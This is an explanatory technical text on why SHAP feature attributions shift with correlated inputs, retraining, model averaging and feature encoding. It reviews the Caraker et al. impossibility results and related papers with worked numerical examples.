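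## Correlated inputs and which features a model learns to use

Correlation also affects SHAP values through training. When two features carry nearly the same information, a learning algorithm can use either one, or any mixture of the two, and reach nearly the same accuracy. Retraining can then reverse their SHAP ranking even if the values are computed without error, because the new model uses the features differently.

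### Equally good models

Suppose an outcome follows $y = x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise}$, where both features have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation $r$. The best linear model has coefficients 1 and 1. A model with coefficients $1 + d$ and $1 - d$ makes predictions that differ from the best ones by $d(x_1 - x_2)$, which adds

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[d^2(x_1 - x_2)^2\bigr] = 2d^2(1 - r)$$

to the mean squared error. Take $d = 0.5$, which gives coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5. If the features are independent, the added error is 0.5, a quarter of the variance of $x_1 + x_2$. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 0.05, or 1.3% of the variance. The mirror-image model, with coefficients 0.5 and 1.5, has exactly the same error. For the row $(1, 1)$, the marginal SHAP values are 1.5 and 0.5 under the first model and 0.5 and 1.5 under the second, so two equally accurate models give opposite rankings.

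In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *All Models Are Wrong, but Many Are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2019) gives a way to measure how widely reliance on each feature ranges across the Rashomon set, which is all the well-performing models in a given class. It defines reliance by a feature's contribution to accuracy over a whole dataset, so it doesn't cover explanations of single predictions.

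*Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) extends the question to Shapley values for individual people. It shows that in ridge regression, the range of a coefficient among models of nearly minimal loss widens as two features become more correlated. In the example above, without a ridge penalty, the first coefficient ranges from $1 - \sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-r^2)}$ to $1 + \sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-r^2)}$ among models whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. This range is 2.3 times as wide at a correlation of 0.9 as at zero, and 7.1 times as wide at 0.99. Once it includes zero, a feature can raise someone's prediction in one model and lower it in another that is equally good.

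The experiments used three datasets on credit and insurance risk. For each dataset, they trained 100 models that differed only in their random seed. They explained every model's predictions for 1,000 people, reusing the same random draws in the explainer so that its noise could not cause differences. When the background consisted of training rows, two models disagreed on which features had a person's three largest Shapley values, or on the signs of those values, 36% to 51% of the time. A top-three feature changed sign in at most 2.4% of comparisons. Sign changes were much more common, at 11% to 37%, among the 36 best of 1,224 models with varying architectures and settings.

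Agreement between models on a prediction was a poor guide to their agreement on its explanation. In two of the three datasets, the two kinds of agreement were practically uncorrelated across people. But Brunet and colleagues did not vary the correlation between features in these experiments, so the figures reflect every way equally good models can differ.

### Lasso, ridge and random forests

The learning algorithm partly determines which of the equally good models a user gets. With the correlation still at 0.9, chance might make $x_1$ look slightly better in one sample, so that its covariance with the outcome is 1.95 and that of $x_2$ is 1.85, instead of 1.9 for both. A gap of this size is typical for about 80 rows when the noise has a standard deviation of 2.

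Least squares magnifies the small gap into coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5. Ridge and lasso minimize half the mean squared error plus a penalty. In this example, the penalty is half the sum of the squared coefficients for ridge and the sum of the coefficients' absolute values for lasso.

| Method | Coefficients if the sample favours $x_1$ | If it favours $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 1.50 |
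| Ridge | 0.70 and 0.61 | 0.61 and 0.70 |
| Lasso | 0.95 and 0 | 0 and 0.95 |

Ridge pulls the coefficients together because, for a given total, the sum of squares is smallest when they are equal. The lasso penalty depends only on the total if both coefficients are positive, so it doesn't discourage an unequal split. A 5% difference in covariance is enough here to remove one feature.

All three methods have a single best solution on this sample, so retraining with another seed would produce the same model. Only new data or different settings could reverse the ranking.

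The lasso drops one of two correlated features when the other's sample covariance is sufficiently larger, whether by chance or because of a real difference. The difference required shrinks as the correlation rises. If the two sample covariances were both 1.9, the same lasso would keep both features and give each a coefficient of 0.47. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) therefore makes too strong a claim when it states that the lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, which makes the ratio between the largest and smallest importance infinite at any positive correlation.

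A random forest trains many decision trees on random resamples of the rows, usually with a random selection of columns at each split, and averages their predictions. One tree may split mostly on $x_1$ and the next on $x_2$. If a fair coin toss decided which of the two features to use at each split, a typical result would be 55 to 45 for 100 splits, a ratio of 1.22, and 5,050 to 4,950 for 10,000 splits, a ratio of 1.02. Adding trees therefore evens out random differences between trees, but it doesn't remove a lead that one feature has because of the sample itself, since every tree's rows are drawn from that sample.

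### Path dependence in gradient boosting

Gradient boosting also combines many trees but builds them in sequence. Each new tree is fitted to the residuals, the errors left by the previous trees, and its output is multiplied by a step size and added to the model. The early trees therefore affect the residuals that later trees fit.

A version with linear learners is easy to follow. Let $y = x_1 + x_2$ without noise, keep the correlation at 0.9, and use the full step size of 1. Each round fits the current residual using one feature.

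1. Both features have a covariance of 1.9 with $y$, so the first choice is arbitrary. If the algorithm picks $x_1$, its coefficient is 1.9, and the residual is $x_1 + x_2 - 1.9x_1 = x_2 - 0.9x_1$.
2. This residual has a covariance of $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$ with $x_1$ and of $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$ with $x_2$. The second round therefore gives $x_2$ a coefficient of 0.19.

The model is now $1.9x_1 + 0.19x_2$, whereas least squares gives both features a coefficient of 1. The model predicts well, explaining 96% of the variance of $y$, but at the row $(1, 1)$ the marginal SHAP value of $x_1$ is ten times that of $x_2$. Starting with $x_2$ instead would swap the two SHAP values.

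Further rounds undo the imbalance. The third reduces the coefficient of $x_1$ to 1.729, and the fourth raises that of $x_2$ to 0.344. Each round leaves the coefficient it changes 10% closer to 1 than the other one was:

| Rounds | Coefficient of $x_1$ | Coefficient of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.900 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.900 | 0.190 |
| 4 | 1.729 | 0.344 |
| 10 | 1.387 | 0.651 |
| 20 | 1.135 | 0.878 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 |

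Stopping early preserves the arbitrary first choice. Developers often stop boosting when the error on held-out data no longer improves, and the remaining 4% of variance may be hard to detect in noisy data. A small step size reduces the problem. With a step of 0.1, the first round gives $x_1$ a coefficient of 0.19. The residual then has a higher covariance with $x_2$ (1.729) than with $x_1$ (1.71), so the second round picks $x_2$ and the coefficients stay close together.

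In this example, more rounds mean less concentration on one feature. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found the opposite with trees. They took a group of five equally useful features with a correlation of 0.9 and measured the largest importance as a share of the group's total. In a single boosted model, this share grew steadily with the number of trees. It stayed flat when they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the models' SHAP values.

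They attribute the growth to first-mover bias, a lasting advantage for whichever feature the model happens to use first. Their algebraic illustration does not establish this, because it assumes an outcome that depends on feature $A$ alone, which makes $A$ the right feature to choose. It shows that after one partial step on $A$, another step on $A$ reduces the error more than a step on its correlate $B$, by a factor of $1/r^2$. They also point out that when both features matter equally, linear boosting alternates between the two.

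Trees may break this alternation in several ways. A split cuts a feature at a threshold, so the residuals have a different shape from those of a linear fit. The feature at the top of a tree also affects which features are useful further down. And if each tree is trained on only a random subset of columns, one feature may get more early splits by chance.

Sampling noise could produce the same growth without any first-mover advantage. In the sample with covariances of 1.95 and 1.85, suppose each round takes a small step on one of the two features at random. The first few rounds give $x_1$ about 51% of the total on average, because both features are useful for predicting what they have in common. Later rounds fit the small difference between them, and the share of $x_1$ rises towards the 75% it has in the least-squares solution. Long training would then concentrate importance on the feature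 the sample happens to favour, regardless of which feature was used first. Separating the two explanations would require forcing the first split onto a chosen feature and checking whether that feature still leads thousands of trees later.

### How much retraining changes the ranking

The main experiment by Caraker and colleagues used 5,000 rows and 50 features in ten groups of five. The outcome depended linearly on the group averages, with effects ranging from 2.0 for the strongest group down to zero. At each correlation level, they repeated the whole procedure 50 times with new data. They measured stability as the mean Spearman correlation between the global importance rankings.

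They compared four procedures, all using the XGBoost library. *One tuned model* is the best of 30 models trained with different settings. *One very large model* has about 15,000 trees. *Seed averaging* trains 30 models with the same settings but different seeds and averages their SHAP values. *DASH* (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) trains 200 models with random settings and limits each tree to between 10% and 50% of the columns. It then discards the less accurate models, selects up to 30 (about 12 in practice) that differ in the features they use, and averages their SHAP values.

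| Correlation within groups | One tuned model | One very large model | Seed averaging | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| 0.7 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.980 | 0.977 |

Unlike the averages, the single models become less stable at high correlations. Seed averaging does as well as the more elaborate DASH, which suggests that independent training matters more than how DASH selects models. These figures combine the effects of new data and new training runs. A further experiment with crossed seeds separates the two.

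The very large model is weaker evidence for first-mover bias than it looks, because overfitting could explain much of its instability. It was already the least stable model at zero correlation, where no feature can substitute for another. It also predicted worse than the tuned model at every correlation, so it isn't one of the equally good models. At a correlation of 0.9, its root mean squared error was 0.733, compared with 0.613 for the tuned model.

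The differences in the table are small (0.958 against 0.977 at a correlation of 0.9), partly because a Spearman correlation over 50 features changes little when features are reordered within groups. If the ten groups kept their order and the five features in each were shuffled in every run, the expected value would still be 0.990. The overlap of the top five features shows the effect much more clearly. At a correlation of 0.9, it was 0.55 for the tuned model, 0.86 for DASH and 0.92 for seed averaging. A random forest matched the averaged models on Spearman correlation but had a top-five overlap of only 0.375.

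Caraker and colleagues also report an "accuracy" for each ranking, meaning its agreement with an ideal in which all five features in a group get equal credit. At the same correlation, the tuned model scores 0.978 and DASH scores 0.988. A model that relies on one of the five features scores lower even when SHAP describes it correctly. The score therefore measures how evenly a method shares credit, and DASH is designed to share it evenly.

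On real data the differences can be far larger:

| Dataset | Features | One tuned model | Seed averaging | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductor | 81 | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California Housing | 8 | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

The Breast Cancer data describe cell samples from 569 patients, and 21 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9, since radius, perimeter and area all measure size. The tuned model's low stability partly reflects the choice of settings, but not changes in the patients, because all 50 repetitions used the same training and test rows. In a separate check, 30 models with different settings had identical validation accuracy on this dataset, so chance largely determines which one is chosen as best. Choosing from 200 candidates instead of 30 lowered the stability further, to 0.339.

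### The impossibility theorem

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues argue that no method of ranking features can avoid this instability without giving something up. Let $\varphi_j(f) \ge 0$ be the global importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, and let $j \succ k$ mean that a ranking places $j$ above $k$. They define three properties:

- **Faithful:** the ranking places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$ in the model it explains.
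- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model in the class.
- **Complete:** for every pair of features, the ranking places one above the other, so there are no ties.

The premise, which they name the Rashomon property, is that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group there are models $f$ and $f'$ that order them differently:

$$\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f) \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f').$$

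**Theorem.** If the Rashomon property holds, no ranking is faithful, stable and complete.

**Proof.** Suppose a ranking has all three properties. By completeness, it places either $j$ above $k$ or $k$ above $j$. If it places $j$ above $k$, stability requires the same order for $f'$. But $k$ is more important in $f'$, so faithfulness requires $k$ above $j$, and a ranking cannot place each feature above the other. If it places $k$ above $j$, the same argument with $f$ in place of $f'$ gives a contradiction. ∎

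The linear models with coefficients $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1.5)$ are an example of $f$ and $f'$. A ranking that puts $x_1$ first is wrong about the second model, and one that puts $x_2$ first is wrong about the first. A ranking that is correct for each model therefore has to change between them.

The proof does little more than restate its premise, since no single order can match two models that order the features differently. Caraker and colleagues themselves call it "deliberately simple". Any substance has to come from showing that the premise holds for models people actually train.

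If exchanging features $j$ and $k$ leaves the data distribution unchanged, and the training algorithm treats all columns alike, then every model that ranks $j$ above $k$ has a counterpart, with the two inputs exchanged, that ranks $k$ above $j$. Both models have the same expected error and are equally likely to result from training. If exact ties never occur, each order therefore has a probability of one half.

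This argument never uses the correlation. Two independent features with equal effects also satisfy it, because sampling noise will make one look slightly more important in one model and the other in the next. Caraker and colleagues list zero correlation as a way out of the theorem, but for features with equal effects it isn't one. What correlation does is make reversals larger and extend them to features whose effects differ. For least squares, the difference between the two estimated coefficients has a standard deviation of

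$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(1-r)}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $n$ the number of rows. With true coefficients of 1.1 and 0.9, 1,000 rows and $\sigma = 1$, the chance that a fitted model puts the weaker feature first is:

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | below 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 0.141 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.447 | 33% |

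A high correlation alone does not make the order of two features' importance unstable. In loan data from Lending Club, applicants' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and the order never became unstable. The theorem also does not distinguish between a pair that reverses once in a thousand training runs and one that reverses in half of them. For a user, the frequency of reversals is more informative than the impossibility result alone.

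The paper's numerical bounds require assumptions beyond the Rashomon property. For gradient boosting, Caraker and colleagues assume that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it, and that out of $T$ trees, the first feature used in a group gets $T/(2-r^2)$ splits and each of the others gets $(1-r^2)T/(2-r^2)$. These assumptions give an importance ratio of $1/(1-r^2)$, or 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9. At that correlation, they measured split-count ratios of 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 at depth 3, 1.9 at depth 6 and 2.5 at depth 10. The formula therefore overstates the imbalance by a factor of between two and four, and they add a fitted correction for shallow trees.

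They verified the theorem and the derivation of the bounds in Lean, a computer proof checker. The core theorem needs no assumptions beyond its premise. The check confirms that the bounds follow from the assumed split counts, but whether XGBoost produces such counts is an empirical question.

### A survey of 77 datasets

Caraker and colleagues tested how often the order of correlated features changes in practice. They trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets, most of them from a standard benchmark collection. In 71 datasets, at least one pair of features had a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. For each such pair, they counted the models in which each feature ranked first, and defined the smaller share as the pair's flip rate. They classed a dataset as unstable if any of its correlated pairs had a flip rate above 10%, meaning that at least three of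 the 20 models disagreed with the majority.

By this test, 52 datasets (68%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 77%) were unstable. Instability affected 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more. Eight of the datasets were also tested with three different settings for the trees, and between four and six of them were unstable under each setting.

A dataset with hundreds of feature pairs can easily meet the criterion of one unstable pair, and the two features in that pair may barely affect the predictions. The paper's introduction describes the result as a change in the "most important feature" in 68% of datasets, but the survey did not test that.

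Caraker and colleagues call the 68% a conservative lower bound because the test has little power. If a pair's true flip rate is 10%, the chance of finding at least three minority models among 20 is only 32%. (The paper also gives this power as about 60%, but that is the figure for a true rate of 15%.) Errors in the other direction are likely too. A pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of reaching that threshold, and in a dataset with 30 such pairs, the chance that at least one reaches it would be 90% if the pairs were independent. The survey is good evidence that reversals among correlated features are common in benchmark data, but it doesn't establish how often they affect the top-ranked features.

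### Conditional SHAP and retraining

Conditional SHAP gives identical columns equal credit whatever the model does with them. But Caraker and colleagues prove that it doesn't solve the problem when the two features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph. As before, the argument is that exchanging the features in a model also exchanges their conditional importances and leaves the expected error unchanged.

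This result concerns only the order of the features, and the gap between their values can vary greatly depending on whether SHAP is marginal or conditional. For the model with coefficients 1.5 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9, the marginal SHAP values at $(1, 1)$ are 1.5 and 0.5, whereas the conditional ones are 1.05 and 0.95. Swapping the coefficients reverses both pairs. The ranking still flips under conditional SHAP, but the two values are nearly equal, so a reader who sees the values as well as the ranks is much less likely to be misled.

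The experiments in the paper use the interventional mode of the shap package, which computes marginal values, so they don't test conditional SHAP. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that this mode only approximates what the theorem covers, but they still conclude that switching to conditional SHAP brings no advantage at the boundary between stable and unstable pairs. Their results also conflict on how much two effects must differ for their order to be stable. At a correlation of 0.9 and an effect difference of 0.2, the flip rate is 48% in one set of runs and zero in another.

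### Averaging SHAP over several models

If reversals come from arbitrary choices during training, averaging over independently trained models should cancel them. For $M$ models the averaged attribution is

$$\bar\phi_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \phi_j(f_m),$$

and its variance across training runs is $1/M$ of the variance for one model. The models $1.9x_1 + 0.19x_2$ and $0.19x_1 + 1.9x_2$, for instance, average to 1.045 for each feature at the row $(1, 1)$. In a synthetic comparison by Caraker and colleagues, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate of correlated pairs from 18.7% to 3.7% at a correlation of 0.9. Bootstrapping the explanation of a single model left the rate at 18.8%, because resampling rows for the explainer doesn't change which features the model uses.

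The number of models required depends on how close the features are. To keep the chance of a wrong order below 5%, Caraker and colleagues derive

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma_{jk}^2}{\Delta_{jk}^2},$$

where $\Delta_{jk}$ is the average difference in importance between the two features and $\sigma_{jk}$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. For the two features of the Breast Cancer data whose order was least stable, worst perimeter and worst area, this gives about 120 models. The measured flip rate was 45% for single models, still 30% for averages of 25, and zero for averages of 50. The zero is probably an artefact, since they had trained only 50 models and any full set of 50 contains the same ones.

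If two features are equally important, averaging over more models cannot justify ranking one above the other, and the result should be a tie. Caraker and colleagues suggest dividing the mean difference between the two features by its standard error over the models and reporting a tie if the result is below 1.96. In terms of the theorem, this gives up completeness. Averaging without such a rule still produces an order, which may be quite stable on one dataset. Chance usually gives one feature a small lead in the sample, and a new sample could reverse it.

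Averaging across models also obscures real differences between features. Caraker and colleagues tested an outcome that depended on only one feature, and included a second, passive feature that was correlated with the first. At a correlation of 0.9, the passive feature had 6.8% of the total importance in a single tuned model and 8.9% under DASH. At 0.95, its share under DASH rose to 17.3%. Some of the averaged models used the passive feature as a substitute for the first, so the average included the importance it had in those models.

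A more basic problem is that the average may describe none of the models. If half the models rely on $x_1$ and half on $x_2$, the average shows a model that relies on both equally, which training never produced. *EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2025) calls this a "ghost" explanation and proposes clustering the SHAP values from repeated training runs before averaging them. It reports well-separated clusters for logistic regression and random forests on two datasets. However, the method subtracts the mean explanation from each run and rescales what remains to length 1. If the runs differ mainly in how they divide credit between two correlated features, this turns every run into one of two nearly opposite points, however small the differences are. Such clusters can indicate that explanations differ in a consistent direction, but judging whether the difference matters requires the unscaled SHAP values.

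Because Shapley values are linear, the average of several models' SHAP values equals the SHAP values of a combined model that averages their outputs, provided the background data is the same. An organisation that uses only one of the models but publishes the averaged values is therefore explaining the combined model instead of the one it uses. This equality holds for signed values, which DASH averages row by row. *The Attribution Impossibility* averages absolute importances instead, so attributions of +1 and −1 average to 1 rather than 0.

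Averaging SHAP values across models may be what the user wants for a question about the data, such as which measurements tend to predict cancer, but it is a problem when someone needs the reasons for a particular decision. In a simulation of loan applications by Caraker and colleagues, with five income features at a correlation of 0.7, the main reason for refusal differed among 25 models for 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants. The averaged values might show salary as the main reason even though the lender's model had relied on the applicant's bonus. The lender could report the income features as one group, or it could base its decisions on the average of all 25 models. With the second option, the averaged SHAP values would explain the actual decision, but every prediction would require running 25 models.

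## Why splitting, merging or recoding features changes their shares

Encoding the same information in different columns can change SHAP values, even without retraining the model. A table can store age as a number, an age band or several yes/no columns, and people usually choose between these for reasons unrelated to explanations. Some choices leave the shares unchanged, but others alter the value function or the set of coalitions, which changes the shares even if the explainer computes them exactly.

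### Recoding one column

Suppose a model adds 0.02 to a score for each year of age. The background rows have ages 30, 40 and 50, which average 40. The person whose score is being explained is 30, so age's share is 0.02 × (30 − 40) = −0.20.

If year of birth replaces age, the person's value in 2026 is 1996 and the background average is 1986. In a model that makes the same predictions, the slope changes sign to −0.02, but the share is still −0.02 × (1996 − 1986) = −0.20.

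This holds for any recoding that treats each column separately and never gives two values the same code. Let $h$ be the recoding and $g$ the model that gives the same output for the recoded row as $f$ gives for the original. Then for every coalition $S$ and background row $z$,

$$g\bigl(h(x)_S,\, h(z)_{\bar S}\bigr) = f\bigl(x_S,\, z_{\bar S}\bigr).$$

When age is recoded as year of birth, each hybrid row gets the same prediction as before, so $v(S)$ and the shares are unchanged. Conditional SHAP doesn't change either, because someone's year of birth gives the same information as their age. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, prove the conditional version for smooth invertible recodings, but the argument also covers an arbitrary renumbering of categories.

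The background data has to be recoded row by row, before any averaging. Suppose an explainer uses the average of two incomes, €10,000 and €90,000, as its single reference value. That average is €50,000, but the average of their logarithms corresponds to €30,000. Switching to log income therefore changes the reference value, which changes the shares.

The other condition is that the model computes the same function, and retraining rarely guarantees this. In ridge regression, for example, measuring age in months instead of years makes the coefficient needed for the same predictions 12 times smaller and the penalty on its square 144 times smaller, so the fitted model will rely more on age unless the analyst standardizes the columns first. A decision tree is less sensitive because it uses only the order of the values, but renumbering unordered categories changes which groups a single split can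 separate.

If a trained pipeline takes the logarithm of income and leaves the other columns alone, the SHAP share of log income is also the share of income. A blog post from the Netherlands eScience Center warns that the SHAP values of preprocessed features generally don't represent the importance of the original ones, except for conversions such as Celsius to Fahrenheit in some versions of SHAP. This warning is justified when different preprocessing leads to a different trained model, but it is too broad for a pipeline that is already trained.

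Invariance also requires an explainer that depends only on the function from inputs to outputs. Marginal SHAP does, but the shares from TreeSHAP's path-dependent option also depend on the order of a tree's splits. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) compared two trees that compute the same function in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, and found that the feature this option ranks first differs between the trees for a sizeable part of the data.

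### Binning

Binning discards information because it gives several values the same code. Suppose the ages 30 and 40 both become 35 and the model keeps its slope of 0.02:

| Age | Share before binning | Age the model receives | Share after binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.20 | 35 | −0.10 |
| 40 | 0 | 35 | −0.10 |
| 50 | +0.20 | 50 | +0.20 |

The average age is still 40, but the model now scores the 30-year-old as a 35-year-old, which halves that person's share. The 40-year-old now gets a share for being below average, although 40 is exactly the average. Neither change shows up in global importance, because the mean absolute share is 0.133 both before and after.

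Binning one column can also change the shares of other columns. Suppose the score is 0.02 × age for smokers and 0 for non-smokers, and the background is three non-smokers aged 30, 40 and 50. For a 30-year-old smoker, the shares are −0.10 for age and 0.70 for smoking. After the same binning, they are −0.05 and 0.75. The smoking column is unchanged, but its share rises because smoking interacts with age, and binning raises the prediction from 0.60 to 0.70.

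Researchers often study binning with a frozen model, a trained model whose parameters stay fixed, and place the binning step in front of it. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, works out what this design measures. Let $q$ replace an age with the number that stands for its bin. It makes no difference whether the explainer first builds a hybrid row and then bins its age, or bins both source rows and then builds the hybrid:

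$$f\bigl(q(x_S, z_{\bar S})\bigr) = f\bigl(q(x)_S,\, q(z)_{\bar S}\bigr).$$

Averaging over the background gives the same $v(S)$ in both cases. For marginal SHAP, explaining a model that includes a binning step therefore gives the same attributions as explaining the original model at a binned row against binned background data. Patel checked this with KernelSHAP on 12 rows under two conditions, and the attributions matched exactly. The equality also holds when the attributions are estimated from a sample of coalitions, as long as both calculations use the same sample.

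Freezing the model's parameters therefore doesn't isolate the explainer's effect, because the model receives different inputs. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender whose model wrongly rejects Ann, aged 30. The other people in the data are 40, 40 and 50. SHAP gives her age a large share of the attribution, so the lender replaces ages with the bands "below 50" and "50 and above" and reports a much smaller share for age.

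With a slope of 0.02 and each band represented by its median age, Ann's share would shrink from −0.20 to −0.05. By Patel's identity, the new explanation is about a 40-year-old applicant. If the lender still decides using exact ages, that explanation doesn't explain Ann's rejection, even if the model would have rejected the 40-year-old too.

The number that represents a bin matters, as well as the bin's edges. In one of Patel's conditions, the oldest of three age bins runs from 44 to 90. The model receives the midpoint, 67, for everyone in that bin, so it scores a 45-year-old as if they were 22 years older.

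The identity does not hold for conditional SHAP. If savings tend to rise with age, knowing that someone is exactly 30 implies lower expected savings than knowing only that they are between 30 and 40. Conditional SHAP uses the exact age if the model does the binning, but only the age band if the explainer receives binned rows.

### Mixing columns

A recoding that mixes columns can change the shares even if it preserves all the information. For example, if the model is $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ and both features have mean 0, the marginal shares at the row $(1, 1)$ are 1 and 1. If we replace the second column with the difference $d = x_2 - x_1$, the model becomes $2x_1 + d$, which makes the same predictions. The row becomes $(1, 0)$, so the shares are now 2 and 0.

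Both answers are valid because the two tables define different Shapley games, even though the first column has the same name and values in both. In the original table, $x_2$ keeps its background value when only $x_1$ is known. In the new table, the difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$ keeps its background value, so setting $x_1$ also changes $x_2$.

Principal component analysis replaces correlated features with uncorrelated weighted sums of all the features, called components. For two standardized features with a positive correlation, these are $p_1 = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $p_2 = (x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt2$. If the model returns $x_1$, then at $(x_1, x_2) = (1, 1)$ the first component gets a share of 1 and the second gets 0. These shares do not determine $x_1$'s share, because knowing any set of components is not equivalent to knowing $x_1$ alone.

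The reliable way to get shares for the original features is to treat the transformation as part of the model and run the explainer on the original columns. Marginal SHAP then gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, which has no effect on the output. Converting the component's share back using its weights, which are 0.71 for each feature, gives 0.71 and 0.71, which add up to 1.41 instead of 1. Squaring the weights gives 0.5 and 0.5, which have the right total but wrongly credit $x_2$.

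### Splitting one feature into several columns

Suppose a model returns 1 if an applicant has a steady job (A) and no missed payments (B), and 0 otherwise. The reference applicant meets neither condition. For an applicant who meets both, whichever feature is added second raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. Each feature comes second in one of the two possible orders, so A and B each have a share of 1/2.

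Now suppose the table records the job twice, once from payroll data and once from tax data. The two columns, A1 and A2, agree in every real row. The model could use them in several ways that produce identical predictions for real people:

| How the model uses A1 and A2 | A1 | A2 | Total for A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It uses only A1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| It uses their average | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
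| It requires both | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| It accepts either | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If the model requires both A1 and A2, each of the three features is equally likely to come last and complete the requirement. If either A1 or A2 is enough, B completes the requirement whenever at least one of them comes before it, which happens in four of the six orders. Splitting A therefore changes B's share, in a direction that depends on how the model handles rows where A1 and A2 disagree.

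The effect grows with the number of columns. With $k$ copies of A, their combined share of the credit is $k/(k+1)$ if the model requires them all and $1/(k+1)$ if one is enough. With 15 copies, these shares are 94% and 6%. If the model were a sum of one term for A and another for B, splitting A would not change B's marginal share.

An extra copy that the model ignores doesn't change marginal SHAP. Filom and colleagues call this property carrier dependence, meaning that removing players that contribute nothing leaves the other shares unchanged. Conditional SHAP, by contrast, gives identical columns equal credit whether or not the model uses them. If A and B are independent and each is true in half of all rows, the average prediction is 0.25 and each feature's share is 0.375. Under conditional SHAP, adding an unused copy of A reduces the combined share of A and its copy to 0.333 and raises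 B's share to 0.417.

Duplicating a feature also distorts rankings when the copies' combined share stays the same. A feature with a share of 0.5 ranks above one with 0.3, but if its credit is split evenly between two columns, each gets 0.25 and ranks below. In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) warn that this can push informative but strongly dependent features to the bottom of a ranking. For the same reason, Patel removed a numerical education column from census data that already listed education by name.

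### One-hot columns and impossible categories

One-hot encoding turns a categorical feature into one yes/no column per category. Dummy encoding does the same but leaves out one category's column and marks that category with zeros in the feature's other columns. In the census data that Patel used, one-hot encoding turns 12 features into 106 columns, and occupation alone would get 15 separate attributions.

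One-hot encoding splits even a yes/no feature into two redundant columns. Hwang, Bell and colleagues note that an explanation may attribute a person's low cancer risk both to "smoker = no" being true and to "smoker = yes" being false. A model could use either column or both, so we learn little about smoking from how the attribution is divided between them.

The explainer treats the columns as separate players, so its hybrids can contain people with two occupations or none. Let a model give nurses a score of 10, teachers 4 and everyone else 0, using one column for nurse and another for teacher. To explain a nurse's score with a teacher as the reference, marginal SHAP needs four predictions. Two trees that check the columns in different orders agree on all real people but disagree on the impossible one:

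| Known columns | Nurse, teacher | Tree that checks nurse first | Tree that checks teacher first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Nurse | 1, 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Teacher | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1, 0 | 10 | 10 |

The first tree gives the nurse column a share of 8 and the teacher column a share of −2, while the second gives them 5 and 1. The teacher column's share changes sign because the trees make different predictions for a nurse who is also a teacher.

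In both cases the sum is 6, the correct difference between a nurse and a teacher. Efficiency guarantees this total when occupation is the only feature in the model. If the model has other features, the total for occupation can be wrong too, as in the example with A and B.

Conditional SHAP avoids impossible rows, but splitting occupation into one column per category still adds players. For someone who isn't a teacher, a coalition with only the teacher column rules out that one occupation without specifying the actual one. When occupation is a single column, a coalition either includes the person's exact occupation or leaves occupation out entirely.

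Averaging background rows can create impossible categories. The average of several category codes can be a fraction, which the encoder would represent as a person with no occupation. Patel therefore used 40 real rows as the background instead of cluster averages.

### Summing shares or grouping columns

There are two common ways to get one share for several columns. One is to compute SHAP for each column and add up the results, as Hwang, Bell and colleagues do for race. The other is to make the whole group a single player, so that its columns are either all known or all missing. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, apply the second approach to a complete division of the features into $m$ groups $G_1, \dots, G_m$. The share of group $G_i$ is

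$$\phi_{G_i} = \sum_{T} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup G_i) - v(T)\bigr],$$

where $T$ runs over all sets of the other groups, $|T|$ is the number of groups in it, and $v(T)$ treats every feature in those groups as known. This is the ordinary Shapley formula with groups as players. Grouping 50 features into five also reduces the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than $10^{13}$.

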